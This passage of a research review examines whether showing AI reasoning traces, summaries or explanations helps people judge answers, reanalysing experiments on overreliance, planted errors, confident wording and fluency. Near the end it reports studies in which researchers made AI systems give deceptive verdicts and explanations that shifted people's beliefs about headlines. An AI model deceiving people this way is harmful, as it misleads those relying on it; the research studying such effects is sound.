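| Summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| For and against | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

The numbers in this breakdown are too small, especially in the first column, to support the fine distinctions that Palod and colleagues draw from them. They conclude, for example, that summaries work very well for people who know the answer but are the least helpful explanation for people who only might solve the problem.

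People in the answer-only group said they knew the answer 35 times, compared with 11 times in the trace group. They said so before seeing any AI output, so the trace cannot have caused the difference. A few unusually knowledgeable people may have ended up in the answer-only group by chance. People were right in 80% of these cases, so the imbalance made the answer-only group look better than it otherwise would have.

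The experiment was meant to study people who can't solve the problems, so the remaining judgments are worth looking at separately. Among these, people who saw only the answer were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and people who saw a trace were right 60% of the time. The trace group accepted more right answers than the answer-only group (74% vs. 52%) and fewer wrong ones (53% vs. 58%). The difference in d' between the groups is about 2.6 standard errors.

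This is the study's best evidence that a trace can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The analysis was unplanned and again treats judgments by the same person as independent, so the result is tentative, though it is a reason to repeat the experiment. It also weakens the claim that traces persuade without informing.

### When the trace seemed to help

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. It is odd that the post-hoc explanations ranked highest, because the model that wrote them never saw R1's reasoning.

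People's sense that a trace had helped was closely related to whether they accepted the answer, but only loosely related to whether the answer was right. The published percentages imply the following counts for the trace group:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace helped | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Trace did not help | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

People found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. They accepted 84% of the wrong answers whose trace they found helpful, and 22% of the other wrong answers.

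This is what we would expect if a feeling of understanding led people to accept wrong answers. But participants judged the answer first, so those who had just rejected it may have been reluctant to credit the reasoning behind it. People may also have found a trace unhelpful because they had noticed something wrong with it, which would explain why they discriminated better in those cases.

### Arguments for and against

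For the two-sided explanations, DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why an answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. The prompt did not indicate whether the answer was correct. For the integral discussed earlier, V3 had to argue against a correct solution. Its main objections were that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or make a mistake when integrating by parts. It also described the sign slip in the worked example.

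A reader who knows some calculus could use this to check the critical step, but other readers would learn only that mistakes are possible, which is true of every answer. Two-sided explanations can therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the objections are more convincing when the answer is wrong. The results suggest that they were, since people accepted right answers 7 points more often and wrong ones 7 points less often than when they saw the answer alone. The figures are encouraging, but each has a margin of error of about 14 points.

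### Solving logic questions with a chatbot

Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger, preregistered experiment. They asked 559 Americans to solve ten logical reasoning questions of the kind used in law school admission tests, with help from an AI chatbot. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and could send as many follow-ups as they liked. The chatbot was right on five of the ten questions. One group saw only its answers, one saw a full reasoning trace before each answer, and one saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer.

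| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The researchers had predicted that both reasoning summaries and full traces would raise scores. Summaries made no difference, and people who saw full traces scored 0.72 points lower than those who saw only answers, a moderate effect (d = 0.54). Both increased trust and enjoyment (how interesting and exciting people found the chatbot).

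All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.74 points with the answer only, 1.96 with the summary and 2.44 with the full trace. They all guessed that they had got about eight questions right, and they were about equally confident in their individual answers. The overestimate was largest in the full-trace group because that group did worse and didn't notice. Fernandes and colleagues suggest instead that full traces inflate people's opinion of their own performance. People were only slightly more confident when right than when wrong, and the format made no significant difference to this.

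Summaries raised trust without raising scores. This is the clearest result because the summary and answer-only groups used the same model. A statistical analysis in the paper links the overestimates more to enjoyment than to trust. Neither finding shows that people accepted more wrong answers.

### What the scores leave open

Fernandes and colleagues do not report how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, and the rate can't be inferred from the scores. A person who copied every answer would score 5, but could score higher by correcting some of the AI's mistakes or lower by rejecting some of its right answers. The full-trace group's lower score could therefore mean that people corrected fewer mistakes or that they rejected more right answers.

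The scores set an upper limit on overreliance. To average 6.18, the answer-only group must have corrected at least 1.18 of the five wrong answers, so they accepted at most 76% of them. The equivalent limits are 78% for the summary and 91% for the full trace. The true rates could be much lower, because someone can reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong option. The summary could also have affected overreliance despite the equal scores. The AI was right exactly half the time, so any extra right answers that people accepted could have been offset by mistakes they no longer caught.

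Participants' descriptions of their approach provide some indirect evidence. In the full-trace group, 35.3% mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if full traces encouraged people to rely on the AI, but the first is only about 1.6 standard errors. The researchers did not sort the answer-only group's comments this way, so there is no baseline.

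### A different model and a button

The full-trace group differed from the others in its model as well as the trace. GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers gave this group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model from the same company. To keep the answers the same across groups, they chose questions on which the two models agreed. But participants could ask follow-up questions, which GPT-5 may have answered better, and the models' writing styles probably differed too.

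The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer, and could answer the question without pressing it. The researchers wanted people to think for themselves first, and they argue that this should have worked against their finding. That is plausible, because similar obstacles have reduced overreliance in other experiments. But a model may consider several options in a raw trace before settling on one, so someone who never pressed the button could have picked up an option that the model later rejected.

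Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both differences and treat the comparison between the summary and the answer alone as the cleanest. They also say their result contradicts the theory that effort explains overreliance, because they take that theory to predict that long, demanding explanations reduce overreliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to reduce overreliance when they are easy to check, and a long trace is more like the written maze directions in their study.

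### Step-by-step explanations in other experiments

A few other recent experiments tested step-by-step or detailed explanations, though not the raw reasoning of a reasoning model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with a step-by-step argument, or its ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

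Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were correct 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2). Doctors accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step argument, and 25.0% or 30.6% with the plain diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. These acceptance rates don't support the researchers' suggestion that the reasoning helped doctors spot the AI's errors.

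Part of the improvement may instead have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right, but not in one limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. The groups were also small, with 23 doctors seeing the step-by-step version.

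The ranked list had the worst results. When its first diagnosis was wrong, doctors accepted it 63% to 80% of the time. Mentioning alternatives is evidently not enough to make people question an answer. The lists gave short reasons for each diagnosis but no arguments against the first one, unlike the two-sided explanations of exam problems.

A further experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* produced the most favorable result. Eighty university students answered ten law school logic questions, of which the AI got six right. With only the AI's answer, students agreed with it on 62.5% of the questions it got right and found the correct answer to 27.5% of those it got wrong. With an explanation by GPT-5, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

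GPT-5 wrote one or two sentences about each of the four options, so students could compare the options without committing to the AI's choice. That may be why this explanation worked better than a one-sided argument. The explanation is much shorter than a reasoning trace and serves a different purpose. Each group also had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which looks like a copying mistake.

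The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained only its chosen answer. Students who saw its explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

*Watching AI Think* (2026) studied the effects of showing a chatbot's reasoning in conversations about personal problems. Depending on the group, the chatbot showed no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking or thinking that emphasized its expertise. The groups differed in how much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it. Personal problems have no established correct answers, so the experiment provides no evidence about overreliance.

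### Why the two trace experiments disagree

Neither of the main experiments gives much support to the claim that showing reasoning raises overreliance. Palod and colleagues measured overreliance directly and found no change with a trace, though the margin of error was wide. Fernandes and colleagues found lower scores with a full trace, which is consistent with more overreliance but does not establish it, and their firmest finding is about trust.

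The experiments gave opposite results on whether a trace helps people reach correct conclusions. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with a trace in the first and 7 points lower in the second. This could be due to chance, given the size of the first study, or to the different model used in the second. The difference between the tasks may also explain it. The high school graduates had almost no way to judge an exam answer without the working, so they could learn something even from a trace they only partly followed. The people answering logic questions did better than the AI without seeing any reasoning, so their own thinking was useful. Reading a long trace may have taken their attention away from the question, as the pricing formula seems to have done in the apartment experiments.

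## Whether readers find the errors in a reasoning trace

A reader can use a trace to reject a wrong answer only after noticing an error in it. It is hard to measure how often readers notice errors in ordinary model output, because someone must first locate each error. Several research teams have therefore planted errors in otherwise sound reasoning and counted how many readers found them. The share ranged from about a quarter to more than nine in ten, partly because the studies differed in the kind of error, the task, the display and how the researchers questioned readers.

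### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

Park and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 800 American crowd workers. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, wrote the reasoning, and the researchers checked it for gaps and inconsistencies. They left some explanations unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. To do this, they removed a step that the verdict depended on, rewrote a step so that it contradicted an earlier one, or added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

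| | Readers reporting an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the researchers had planted no error, 15.5% of readers still reported one, so the other rates need to be compared with that baseline. The signal detection measure d', which here describes how well readers separate flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, not right answers from wrong ones, is 0.75 for missing steps, 1.44 for invented details and 1.51 for contradictions. About a third of readers missed the contradictions, which they could have found by reading the text, and about a third missed the invented details, which they could have checked against the picture.

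People's agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system were closely correlated (r = 0.82), and both were lower among people who reported an error. People who caught a planted error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it, which was about the same as for people who had read reasoning without a planted error. An error that readers overlook therefore seems to barely reduce trust in the system. But Park and colleagues could not assign people to notice or miss an error, so it may also be that people who already agree with a verdict read the reasoning less critically and miss errors as a result.

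### Why missing steps are the hard case

A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail because there is no sentence to object to. The reader has to work out what the argument needs and then see that it isn't there, which is close to constructing the argument themselves. The researchers also smoothed the surrounding sentences after removing a step, so the text still read well.

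Ordinary arguments often leave out premises. "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal" doesn't mention that all men are mortal, and nobody objects. Readers of the moral reasoning may likewise have supplied the missing step themselves, sometimes reasonably. They were asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and a missing step is arguably neither. The low figure for missing steps probably reflects some disagreement about what counts as an error, as well as failure to notice.

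Language models have the same difficulty. The six models that Park and colleagues tested found 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate check, a model found 31% of the missing steps when asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three error types. It wrongly flagged 20% of the clean reasoning in both cases. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it then flagged half of the clean reasoning too. People might also find more gaps if they were told to look for them, but the researchers did not test this.

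Park and colleagues also report that missing steps are the most common error in reasoning that models write without interference. The evidence for this is weaker, because they used a model to find the errors. In one check, the model flagged 23% of GPT-5.2's reasoning, hardly more than the 20% of clean reasoning it flagged by mistake.

The result for missing steps matters most for reasoning summaries, which leave out steps by design. Nearly every summary has gaps, so a gap is no sign that the omitted part contains an error.

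### When readers dislike the verdict

Moral questions have no answer key. Park and colleagues took their scenarios from a benchmark in which annotators had labeled each one acceptable or unacceptable, and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the label. Half of the participants saw a verdict that conflicted with it. These people were much more likely to report errors in the reasoning:

| Readers reporting an error | Verdict matches label | Verdict conflicts with label |
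|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

The rate of reported errors rose by 17 to 27 points whether or not the reasoning contained a planted error. Readers therefore seem to have become more willing to report errors, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. For contradictions, sensitivity (d') was 1.88 when the verdict matched the label and 1.53 when it conflicted, although the first figure is imprecise because so few people reported errors in the clean reasoning.

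Not all of the 27% were necessarily mistaken. A moral argument can be complete, consistent and factually accurate and still give one consideration too much weight, so a reader who thinks the verdict is wrong has some reason to suspect the reasoning too. The sign error in the integral discussed earlier is different, because K = −1 is false whatever the reader thinks of the final answer.

If disagreement prompts people to look for errors, readers with no opinion about the answer lack that prompt. Someone who expects the area under a curve to be about 0.5, for example, might recheck a solution that ends in 4.5. The high school graduates who judged exam solutions for Palod and colleagues mostly had no such expectations.

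### Confident wording and statements of certainty

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, by adding words such as "definitely" and "obvious" to some versions and "might" and "perhaps" to others. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes readers check reasoning less closely, especially for missing steps.

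These percentages appear to cover the clean reasoning as well as the flawed, because they average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning in the experiment (47.6%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58.2%). A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors whether or not the reasoning contained any. They would then leave more real errors unreported, but they wouldn't necessarily be worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound.

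Statements of certainty also affected trust. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions each, with a model's answer and its reasoning. The reasoning was either correct or flawed, and ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted the answer in 94% of cases when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it was flawed. They accepted it in 96% of cases when the model expressed certainty, 91% when it expressed neither and 84% when it expressed doubt, so the added sentence made a slightly larger difference than the quality of the reasoning.

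The published example suggests that the 86% doesn't reflect overreliance. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answers that it isn't. The flawed reasoning says that Miami is in California, then that it lies on the Atlantic, and concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Because the answer is the same in both versions, a person who notices the mistake about California should still accept the answer. If the other questions were similar, the 86% mostly shows that people don't reject a right answer because of a bad argument.

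Sun and colleagues also had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so their experiment could not test the claim in their discussion that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning. Some participants saw the reasoning immediately, others after a delay, and the rest only if they pressed a button. Acceptance did not differ significantly between these groups, but each had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

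The two experiments gave different results on whether sounding certain raises trust. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues showed everyone all three versions, so participants could compare a confident model with a hesitant one. In the moral experiment, each person read only one piece of reasoning, so they couldn't compare tones. Sun and colleagues' wording, "I feel very certain", is also harder to overlook than the few adverbs in the moral experiment.

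### Plain text, plans and diagrams

If people miss errors because reasoning is hard to follow, a better layout might help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering in each format, and the researchers planted single errors in some of the solutions. One of the six formats was a direct answer. The results for the other five were:

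| | Voted most helpful | False alarms on clean solutions | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| A plan, then its execution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

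The last column covers flawed solutions in which the reader picked a specific step as wrong. The plan got the most votes but plain text gave the best results, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most.

The counts support only part of this. The difference between plain text and the plan in how often people located errors would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.004 by Fisher's exact test, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). But the difference in false alarms was only two people versus five, and the plan got only two more votes than plain text. On more specific questions, people's opinions were fairly accurate. They most often chose plain text as best for detecting errors and the series of smaller questions as best for locating them, and those two formats had the highest rates of located errors.

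The set of flawed solutions was also small and uneven. Most formats had only six, one for each of three arithmetic and three logic problems. The smaller-questions and template formats had nine each, because the researchers also planted errors in their solutions to the factual questions. With so few, one or two ambiguous errors could account for a poor result. There is some sign of this in the plan format, where none of the 12 readers who found the right step also chose the error type that the researchers had recorded, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. A plan may also contain a mistake that its execution repeats, so readers could reasonably choose either step.

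Across all six formats, readers flagged 163 of the 173 flawed solutions, or 94%. That rate is much higher than in the moral experiment, but each person saw the same problem in every format, with errors in only some versions. Readers could have noticed that something was wrong by comparing versions, which chatbot users normally can't do because they see only one.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by giving each student only one format. The 125 students checked ten solutions to grade-school math problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive displays. The displays placed a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each variable its own color and let students move through the steps.

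| | Judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The first column therefore can't show whether the displays improved students' judgment or made them more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because being more suspicious doesn't help a student identify which of four to seven steps is wrong. All three displays were significantly better than plain text on this measure. The differences in time were not significant in direct comparisons.

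Zhou and colleagues used nine types of error, including wrong calculations, missing steps and confused units. They found no significant difference between formats for any single type, but each student saw each type only once, so these comparisons were weak. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake. Since the displays changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which feature helped. For example, the problem summary alone may have made it easier to spot a number copied wrongly into the solution.

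Highlighting can also make people too accepting. *HoT* (2025) tested solutions that highlight the facts they take from the question. People checked these about 25% faster than solutions without highlights. They were better at recognizing when the model's answer was correct (84.5%, compared with 78.8% without highlights), but worse at recognizing when it was wrong (54.8%). Similarly, explanation A in the invented example made the reader more willing to accept everything. The two-minute limit per question may have encouraged people to rely on the highlights.

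These studies conflict on whether people prefer formats that help them less. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students rated plain text lowest and were most satisfied with the diagram, which also produced the best results. But each student rated only the format they had used, whereas participants in the six-format study chose between formats they had seen.

### Length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged GPT-5's responses to 15 critical thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a given assumption. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the analysis intact but changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed. They sorted the responses into three groups by length.

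| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right responses accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong responses accepted | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| d' | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

People did best with medium-length responses, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted. But the seven wrong responses were split into three groups, with only two or three in each, so a couple of unusually easy questions could have produced the pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong medium-length responses that people accepted runs from about 29% to 64%, and it is probably too narrow because the analysis did not allow for differences between people.

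People often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the analysis above it. Some noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But most people accepted the wrong short and long responses, although they did analytical work for a living and were paid $70 an hour to take part. The questions depend on fine distinctions, which may be why people missed these contradictions more often than those in the moral reasoning.

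Planted-error studies with short, orderly solutions probably overstate how many errors people would find in a raw trace. The longest response had only 150 words, and the solutions in the six-format study averaged about four steps. Real traces can run from dozens of steps to more than a hundred, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026). In that study, nine experienced users looked for errors in a trace. Several found it too long or repetitive, and four said they couldn't follow conclusions back to their premises, particularly where the model had corrected itself or changed direction.

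Chen and colleagues built a tool to help readers find errors in a reasoning trace. It divides the trace into sentences, maps which ones depend on which, searches the web for evidence about factual claims and checks inferences with a logic program. It also flags claims for which the evidence is missing or conflicting, so users still have to decide which warnings are justified. Interviews with 16 users were favorable, but interviews can't measure how many errors people would have missed without the tool.

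### Readers who can check and readers who cannot

Knowledge of the subject appears to help readers find errors. Steinbach (2025) found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing inaccurate feedback from a language model. The students who checked grade-school math had all taken a mathematics course beyond high school, so most could presumably have solved the problems themselves. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well people who need the AI's help would do.

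Learners new to a subject are worse at finding errors. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025) reports that most participants struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors, even though they could use reading materials and the internet, and that the errors they missed harmed their learning. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, the researchers had programmed the errors into a chatbot that taught introductory statistics.

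The experienced users in the study by Chen and colleagues said they searched the web and compared the trace with what they already knew. A model's own explanation may be a poor substitute for these checks, since *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that such explanations increased reliance and made people worse at detecting wrong answers. None of the planted-error experiments gave a long trace to people who could not solve the problem themselves, although those people are the most likely to depend on it.

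## Is fluency the cause?

In several experiments, people accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. The fluency argument predicts this, but so do at least four other ideas about how people respond to explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need to vary an explanation's wording while keeping its content the same, or vary the content while keeping the wording the same.

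### Explanations as evidence

An explanation can be evidence that an answer is right even for a reader who can't check it. Suppose an AI can make a convincing case for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and a reader starts out thinking that an answer is as likely to be right as wrong. On seeing a convincing case, the reader should raise that probability to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

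Bayes' rule applies to a convincing case for an answer as it does to a fluent statement. The case should slightly raise a reader's confidence in the answer, unless the AI defends its wrong answers as convincingly as its right ones.

A small change in how likely an answer seems to be right can greatly change what people accept. A reader who knows that the AI is right 45% of the time, and who accepts an answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, will reject everything when there are no explanations. Suppose the AI then gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation raises the probability that the answer is right to 51%, so the reader accepts it. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, has risen from zero to 70%, yet the reader makes 57 correct judgments out of 100 instead of 55. A rise in overreliance therefore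 doesn't show that readers have reasoned badly, let alone that fluency misled them.

Post-hoc explanations that argue for every answer, like those Palod and colleagues used, may be no evidence that an answer is right. People may believe them anyway out of habit, because elsewhere a good argument is usually some evidence for its conclusion. If so, telling them that the AI will argue just as well for any answer should remove most of the effect. If ease of reading is responsible, much of the effect should remain, because the warning doesn't make the text harder to read.

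### When easy text is easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute overreliance to the effort of checking. If clear wording makes an explanation easier to check, people should accept fewer wrong answers, as they did when the maze path was easy to see. The fluency argument implies nearly the opposite, that clear wording should lead people to accept more wrong answers because they take ease for truth.

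Clear wording might make an error easier to find and also make the reader feel less need to look for one. Which effect is stronger should depend on whether the text contains an error the reader could find. If ease misleads people, it should mislead them most in texts that give them nothing to check, such as a summary that leaves out the reasoning steps.

### Belief bias

People also tend to approve of an argument when they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In the classic demonstration, *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates four short passages each and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. The premises of one argument were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not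 cigarettes, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. But the conclusion is true, and most students accepted arguments like this one.

| Students accepting the argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Students separated valid from invalid arguments fairly well when the conclusion was unbelievable (d' of about 1.3), but not at all when it was believable. However, 22 of 24 students accepted both kinds of argument when the conclusion was believable, which left little room for a difference to appear.

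*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes one explanation, called selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The students' own accounts of their reasoning are consistent with this. *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, by Lambell, Evans and Handley, reports that the bias was associated mainly with starting from the conclusion, and better reasoning with starting from the premises. An interface that shows the answer before the reasoning may therefore encourage the bias.

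Belief bias can't easily explain why people who see an explanation accept the AI's answer more often than people who see only the answer, since both groups start with the same beliefs. But it may explain why an explanation sways some readers more than others. Readers who already lean towards the AI's answer would examine its reasoning less, so the explanation should sway them most. If fluency is the cause, readers with no opinion should be swayed most, because psychologists have mostly found fluency effects with statements people are unsure about. Researchers could test this by asking people their opinions before showing them anything.

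### Confident wording and signs of competence

Readers may also accept an answer because it sounds as if someone competent wrote it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write more or less assertively, and asked crowd workers to mark errors in the responses. The workers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did when they checked a sample themselves, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers report fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning.

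Language models can be persuasive without sounding certain or being easy to read. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that the models' texts were harder to read and expressed less certainty than the human ones. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts about artificial sweeteners or versions that AI systems had passed along about a hundred times. They rated the AI versions 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale, whether the original was hedged or assertive. The effect on readers' intentions was weaker, and the texts' content may also have changed as they were passed along.

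*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans* (2025) suggests that models' sophisticated language may signal expertise, but finds that complexity alone does not fully explain why they were more persuasive than humans. As the questions went on, people became less willing to follow a deceptive model but stayed as willing to follow a truthful one. If the two models wrote in a similar style, people must have been responding to something in what the deceptive one told them.

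If acceptance depends on signs of competence rather than fluency, a more confident tone should raise it even when the text is no easier to read. Easier wording should make no difference if the tone, length and technical vocabulary stay the same.

### Enjoyment and overestimated scores

The most direct evidence for fluency in AI reasoning comes from Fernandes and colleagues, whose participants solved logic questions with a chatbot and overestimated their scores. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which asks whether a treatment affects an outcome by way of something in between. They tested two candidates, trust and enjoyment. For enjoyment of the chatbot with a full trace, the calculation goes like this:

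1. Compared with seeing only answers, seeing a trace raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations.
2. Among people who saw the same format and reported equal trust, each additional standard deviation of enjoyment went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation.
3. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.067 standard deviations (95% CI 0.018 to 0.129).

The result for summaries was almost the same. The path through trust was not significant, and Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with processing fluency.

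The indirect effect through enjoyment is small, at about 0.14 of a question. People given full traces overestimated their scores by 0.70 questions more than people given only answers, so enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of that difference.

The second step is also only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to formats, but they could not randomly assign how much people enjoyed the chatbot. People rated their enjoyment after finishing all the questions, so some may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they thought they had done well. Others may give high ratings to everything. A mediation analysis can show that the data fit a proposed chain of causes, but it can't rule out these alternatives.

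A further difficulty is that the three groups gave about the same estimates of their own performance. If enjoyment inflated people's opinion of how they had done, those who saw a trace should have given clearly higher estimates.

The analysis also doesn't firmly separate enjoyment from trust. The two were correlated at 0.65, and trust also had a significant indirect effect when the researchers tested it alone. With both in the model, the slopes were 0.15 for enjoyment and 0.09 for trust. By a rough calculation, that difference is only about half a standard error.

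Even a firm result about enjoyment would not be evidence about fluency, because the questionnaire measured how interesting, exciting and novel people found the chatbot. A puzzle can be exciting because it is hard, and a novel text is often less fluent than a familiar one. A second scale in the questionnaire measured clarity, efficiency and ease of use, which is closer to fluency, though it covers the whole chatbot, not just the text. The mediation analysis omitted this scale. Its averages, on a range from −3 to 3, were 0.89 for answers only, 1.07 for full traces and 0.94 for summaries. People therefore found the chatbot with the long raw trace at least as clear and easy to use as the one with the short summary.

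Fernandes and colleagues recommend making traces seem less fluent, for example by removing rhetorical features and human-like touches. The analysis is too weak to support this advice. If the effort of checking a trace affects how much people rely on it, making traces harder to read might even increase overreliance.

### Explanations for false headlines

Changing an explanation's content is another way to test whether people respond to more than smooth wording. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3,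 an early language model. Everyone received both honest feedback and deceptive feedback, which called true headlines false or false headlines true.

The final ratings below come from adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest AI | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, deceptive AI | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, honest AI | 3.62 | 3.77 |
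| True headline, deceptive AI | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The false verdict caused most of the change in belief. The explanation raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones by about a further quarter of a point each. Together they made people believe false headlines slightly more than true ones. The paper gives larger figures for the explanations' contribution, 0.32 and −0.72, but these are interaction terms, not the change in belief itself. In a parallel experiment with 610 people and trivia statements, adding explanations to deceptive verdicts had no clear effect.

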